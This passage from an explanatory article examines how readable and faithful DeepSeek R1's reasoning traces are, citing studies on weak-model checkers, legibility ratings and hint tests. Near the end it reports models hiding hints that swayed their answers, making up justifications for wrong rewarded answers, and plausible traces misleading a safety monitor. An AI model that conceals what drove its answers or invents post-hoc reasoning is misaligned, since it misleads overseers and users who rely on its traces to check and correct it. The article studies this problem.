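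In the same paper, the researchers tested which kind of trace was best for training other models by fine-tuning four small models on each kind. R1's traces produced the highest accuracy in three of them. The algorithm's traces, which people found easiest to follow, did worse than the summaries and explanations. The researchers conclude that developers should optimize traces for performance alone and generate separate explanations for users.

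That would help someone who only wants to understand an answer, but it wouldn't help much with checking one. A separate explanation has the same weakness as R1's summary, because someone still has to compare it with the trace. The studies also didn't measure whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati did measure this in their experiment, and found that seeing R1's full trace made people no better at rejecting wrong answers.

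Long traces may be less of a problem for software than for a human checker. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of how well monitors can detect misbehavior from traces, finds that longer traces are typically easier to monitor.

### Weaker models as readers

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used small models to test how much a trace helps a less capable reader. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They gave the opening part of a trace to a model with 1 billion or 3.8 billion parameters and had it finish the problem. They repeated this with progressively longer openings and averaged the small models' accuracy across all the lengths.

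A trace scores well on this measure if a weak reader can use its steps before reaching the end. R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, ranked third of the 12 models, but only 11th for brevity and eighth for avoiding repetition. Longer traces generally helped the small models more, but adjusting for length left the ranking broadly similar, so R1-0528's good result probably doesn't come from length alone.

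Copying R1's style was not enough to get the same result. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples ranked 11th. It may also have ranked low because it was smaller and learned from an earlier version of R1.

A second test was closer to a human checker's job. A small model read a complete trace and judged whether it was correct. Some traces contained a reasoning model's own mistakes. In others, a larger model had slipped in a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the end in the same confident tone. Roytburg and colleagues scored the judgements using F1, which combines the share of wrong traces that the checker flagged with the share of flagged traces that really were wrong. A perfect checker scores 1. These are the average scores for the 3.8-billion-parameter checker:

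| Subject | Planted errors | Models' own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| LSAT logic | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Science | 0.27 | 0.23 |

R1's mathematics traces were easier to check than average, scoring 0.90 for planted errors and 0.85 for its own errors. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with higher accuracy and shorter traces, scored 0.83 and 0.47. This is good evidence that R1's long-winded style helps a checker somewhat, at least in mathematics.

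The results for science are much worse, which Roytburg and colleagues attribute to missing knowledge. A checker can redo a line of algebra using only what is on the page, but can't tell that way whether a stated fact about a chemical is true. Checking the n = 12 trace also takes some outside knowledge, because a reader who has never heard of stationary points would probably miss the gap.

Roytburg and colleagues included no human readers in their study, and small models may be a poor substitute for them. For example, repetition could help a small model follow an argument but make a person stop paying attention.

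### Legibility and coverage

R1 also did well in a Google DeepMind evaluation. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. The questions came from difficult benchmarks, including GPQA and AIME.

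R1 averaged 99.2% of the maximum score for legibility and 98.1% for coverage. A second rater, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave it 97.8% and 97.0%. These scores are consistent with the finding that much of R1's reported gibberish came from a faulty host.

Under the rating instructions, a trace that answers an English question with a complete argument in German gets 0 for legibility but 4 for coverage. The raters noticed that R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, and it was the only one of the five models tested to change languages. Emmons and colleagues did not test R1-Zero, which could have lost many more points for switching languages.

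To test whether the ratings were valid, the researchers deliberately damaged good traces. Encoding the text or replacing its words with nonsense reduced legibility to 50% or less, and deleting reasoning steps reduced coverage. The rater can therefore detect severe damage, but the test doesn't show how often it would notice a single missing argument. A capable rater might fill in the step about convexity without realizing that a student couldn't.

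A trace can also score highly when its reasoning is unsound. In one example in the instructions, a model correctly calculates the longest side of a right-angled triangle as 5. It then rejects this result and uses a made-up "Newton's law of triangles" to get 2.92, but still gives 5 as its answer. The trace gets full marks on both measures because it includes the necessary reasoning and is readable.

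More importantly for a checker, Emmons and colleagues rated only traces that led to correct answers, to avoid penalizing a model for being confused by a question it couldn't solve. This makes sense for their purpose, but the high scores are no evidence about traces that lead to wrong answers, which a checker most needs to catch. Even among correct answers, the rater found some R1 traces that left out most of the required calculations and others that contradicted part of the final answer.

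### When a readable trace isn't faithful

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues state that their scores don't measure faithfulness, and a human checker can't establish it just by reading the trace.

The n = 12 problem appeared in the 1991 AIME, and solutions have been online for years, so V3-Base may have seen the answer during training. If the model recalled 12 and then wrote a derivation leading to it, the text could look the same as if it had worked the answer out.

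A checker could learn more by changing the problem. If the numbers add up to 577 instead of 17, the same steps give n = 408, an answer much less likely to be on the web. Getting 408 would be good evidence that the model can use the method, though it wouldn't prove how the model got 12 the first time.

Style is also a poor guide to whether R1 is really checking its work, because the cold-start data taught it the phrases people use when checking as well as how to check. In the n = 12 trace, R1 writes "wait" four times, and none of them leads to a correction.

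Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news article, describes a more direct test of faithfulness. In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions and looked for cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. R1 mentioned the hint in its trace in 39% of those cases, compared with 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the other 61% of R1's cases, a reader would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models often made up justifications for those answers.

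Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that this kind of test is too strict, because a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures. The 39% is therefore a better measure of how often R1 disclosed a hint than of how often its traces were faithful.

A plausible trace can also mislead a monitor. Exame reports a safety simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51% when it could also read the full trace. OpenAI did not explain why the monitor did worse with the trace or say how many cases the comparison included. The result may be unusual, since *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors generally do better with traces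 than with actions alone.

Even a faithful trace can't show reasoning that the model never wrote down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction in base models to better reasoning without a written trace. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gathers more evidence for this link.
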